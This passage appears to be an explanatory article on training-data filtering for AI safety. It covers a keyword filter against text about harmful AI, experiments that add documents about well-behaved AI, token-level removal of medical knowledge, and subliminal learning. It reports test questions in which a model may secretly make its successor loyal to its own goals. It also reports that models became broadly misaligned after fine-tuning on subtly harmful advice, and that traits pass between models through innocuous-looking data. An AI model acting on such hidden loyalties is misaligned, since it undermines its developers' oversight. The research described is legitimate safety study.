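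The handwritten list has 685 terms and two rules. The first rule removed any document that contained any of 221 terms, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical vocabulary such as "transformer", the standard design for language models. The second rule removed any document that contained both a term for an intelligent machine or being, such as "robot", and any of 336 mostly negative words, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The two words could be anywhere in the document.

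The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. The team replaced them with repeats of other documents and trained a model the same size as O'Brien and colleagues'. They gave the model questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, drawn from a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%. The filtered model did about as well on general tests, averaging 0.48 against the unfiltered model's 0.49.

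### What else went missing

The list removed much more than frightening stories about AI, so the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't show that those stories were to blame. The keywords that triggered the filter most often were mainly ordinary machine-learning terms, including "machine learning" and "neural networks". As printed, the entry "transformer" would also match pages about electrical transformers. The negative words include "goals", so the filter would probably also have removed a football report that mentioned a club's AI scouting software. The team accepted such mistakes to catch nearly every negative portrayal, and warns that the method is probably unsuitable for training a real product.

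The filtered model had therefore been trained on very little text about AI of any kind. As a result, it may have treated the question as one about a person and chosen the answer that sounds more decent, which could explain why its rate was 31% rather than the 50% expected from random choice. The team's personality tests give this some support. The filtered model's answers there were closer to random, which the team attributes to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

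An experiment could separate the explanations by removing only the neutral technical writing and leaving the frightening stories in. It would be fairly cheap, at the team's estimate of about $35,000 a model.

When the team added text about misaligned AI throughout training, the misaligned rate rose from 45% to 51%, but it didn't change on the textbook questions. When they added it only in the last 1% of training, the rate rose to 74%, and to 68% on the textbook questions. Stories about bad AI can clearly influence a model, at least if it reads them late in training, but it is less clear how much of the original 45% comes from such stories.

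### Adding text instead

Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing descriptions of bad AI. The team had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a situation like one in the test and makes the aligned choice. These documents made up about 1% of the text once mixed into the unfiltered corpus. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

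These documents were a mixture of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and fiction. Stories alone did considerably worse. In one experiment, the team added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. They suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from a novel to a question about designing its successor. The more effective documents also resembled the test much more closely, which may explain part of the fall to 9%.

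The team then gave every model the same post-training, in which it learned from example conversations and from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Pretraining data | Before | After | After, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered with the list | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |
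| Filtered, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 16% | 7% |

*Share of misaligned answers, from* *Alignment Pretraining**. The added documents ran through the whole of pretraining.*

Post-training cut the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instructions in the prompt. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI ended with a lower rate than the filtered one. As with the 4chan posts, some exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. This did not happen when the team added the stories late, and those models ended up worse than the unfiltered one.

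Most of the benefit of the well-behaved examples remained. Once the data included them, adding filtering made little difference, and it made the result slightly worse when the model had no special instructions. Other kinds of training can also produce low rates of misaligned answers. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, chose the misaligned answer 15% of the time without this team's list or documents.

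All of these rates come from simple two-choice questions, which may not predict well how a model behaves when it does real work with real tools. No version resisted a later round of training on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, and all four main models became misaligned well beyond those subjects.

### Removing passages instead of documents

Both projects deleted whole documents. In their experiment with medical text, Rathi and Radford also tried removing only the passages on the unwanted subject.

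Token-by-token filtering of dangerous knowledge should use a classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token, because a word list would miss too much. For example, deleting "catheter" from "insert the catheter" removes the noun but leaves the rest of the instruction.

Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to label training examples token by token, which would have taken people a very long time. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated even one, to catch whole phrases. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to sort the full corpus.

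One way of dropping the medical tokens let the model read them but didn't train it to predict them, which kept the sentences intact. The other replaced them with a placeholder and worked better, probably because a model can learn something about a word just by using it to predict the words that follow.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was far less effective, since the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

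Filtering toxic text can leave a model worse at recognising toxicity, so a model with no medical knowledge might also fail to recognise medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

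Their explanation is that the first model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than separating toxic uses of a word from harmless ones. It had more trouble telling missing subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a model like this to refuse a whole forbidden field, but would struggle to make it refuse only part of one.

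The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small number of errors made the filter much less effective. A lower cutoff can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it also removes more harmless text.

Rathi and Radford did not compare their method with a word list. Their models were also too small to test whether the method would keep a leading model from learning something truly dangerous. A more capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through. They also point out that some text improves a skill without containing any knowledge of the subject, so a filter that looks for the subject will miss it.

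### Traits that no word gives away

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of this. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the passing of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through data that doesn't explicitly mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that students picked up a liking for particular animals or trees, and in some cases misalignment, from number sequences, computer code or written-out reasoning.

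No word list can stop this, because even a long list of animal names matches nothing in a column of numbers. A classifier that looks for text about animals has the same problem, however well it uses context. Later work has found many more datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways that people who read the data often fail to predict.

The finding matters most for model-written training text, including documents like those the *Alignment Pretraining* team added. A developer who found no unwanted words in those documents would still need to test the trained model. The finding matters much less for a filter like O'Brien and colleagues', because the traits in Cloud and colleagues' experiments were preferences and tendencies, and there is no sign that a model could learn the details of a laboratory procedure from a list of numbers.
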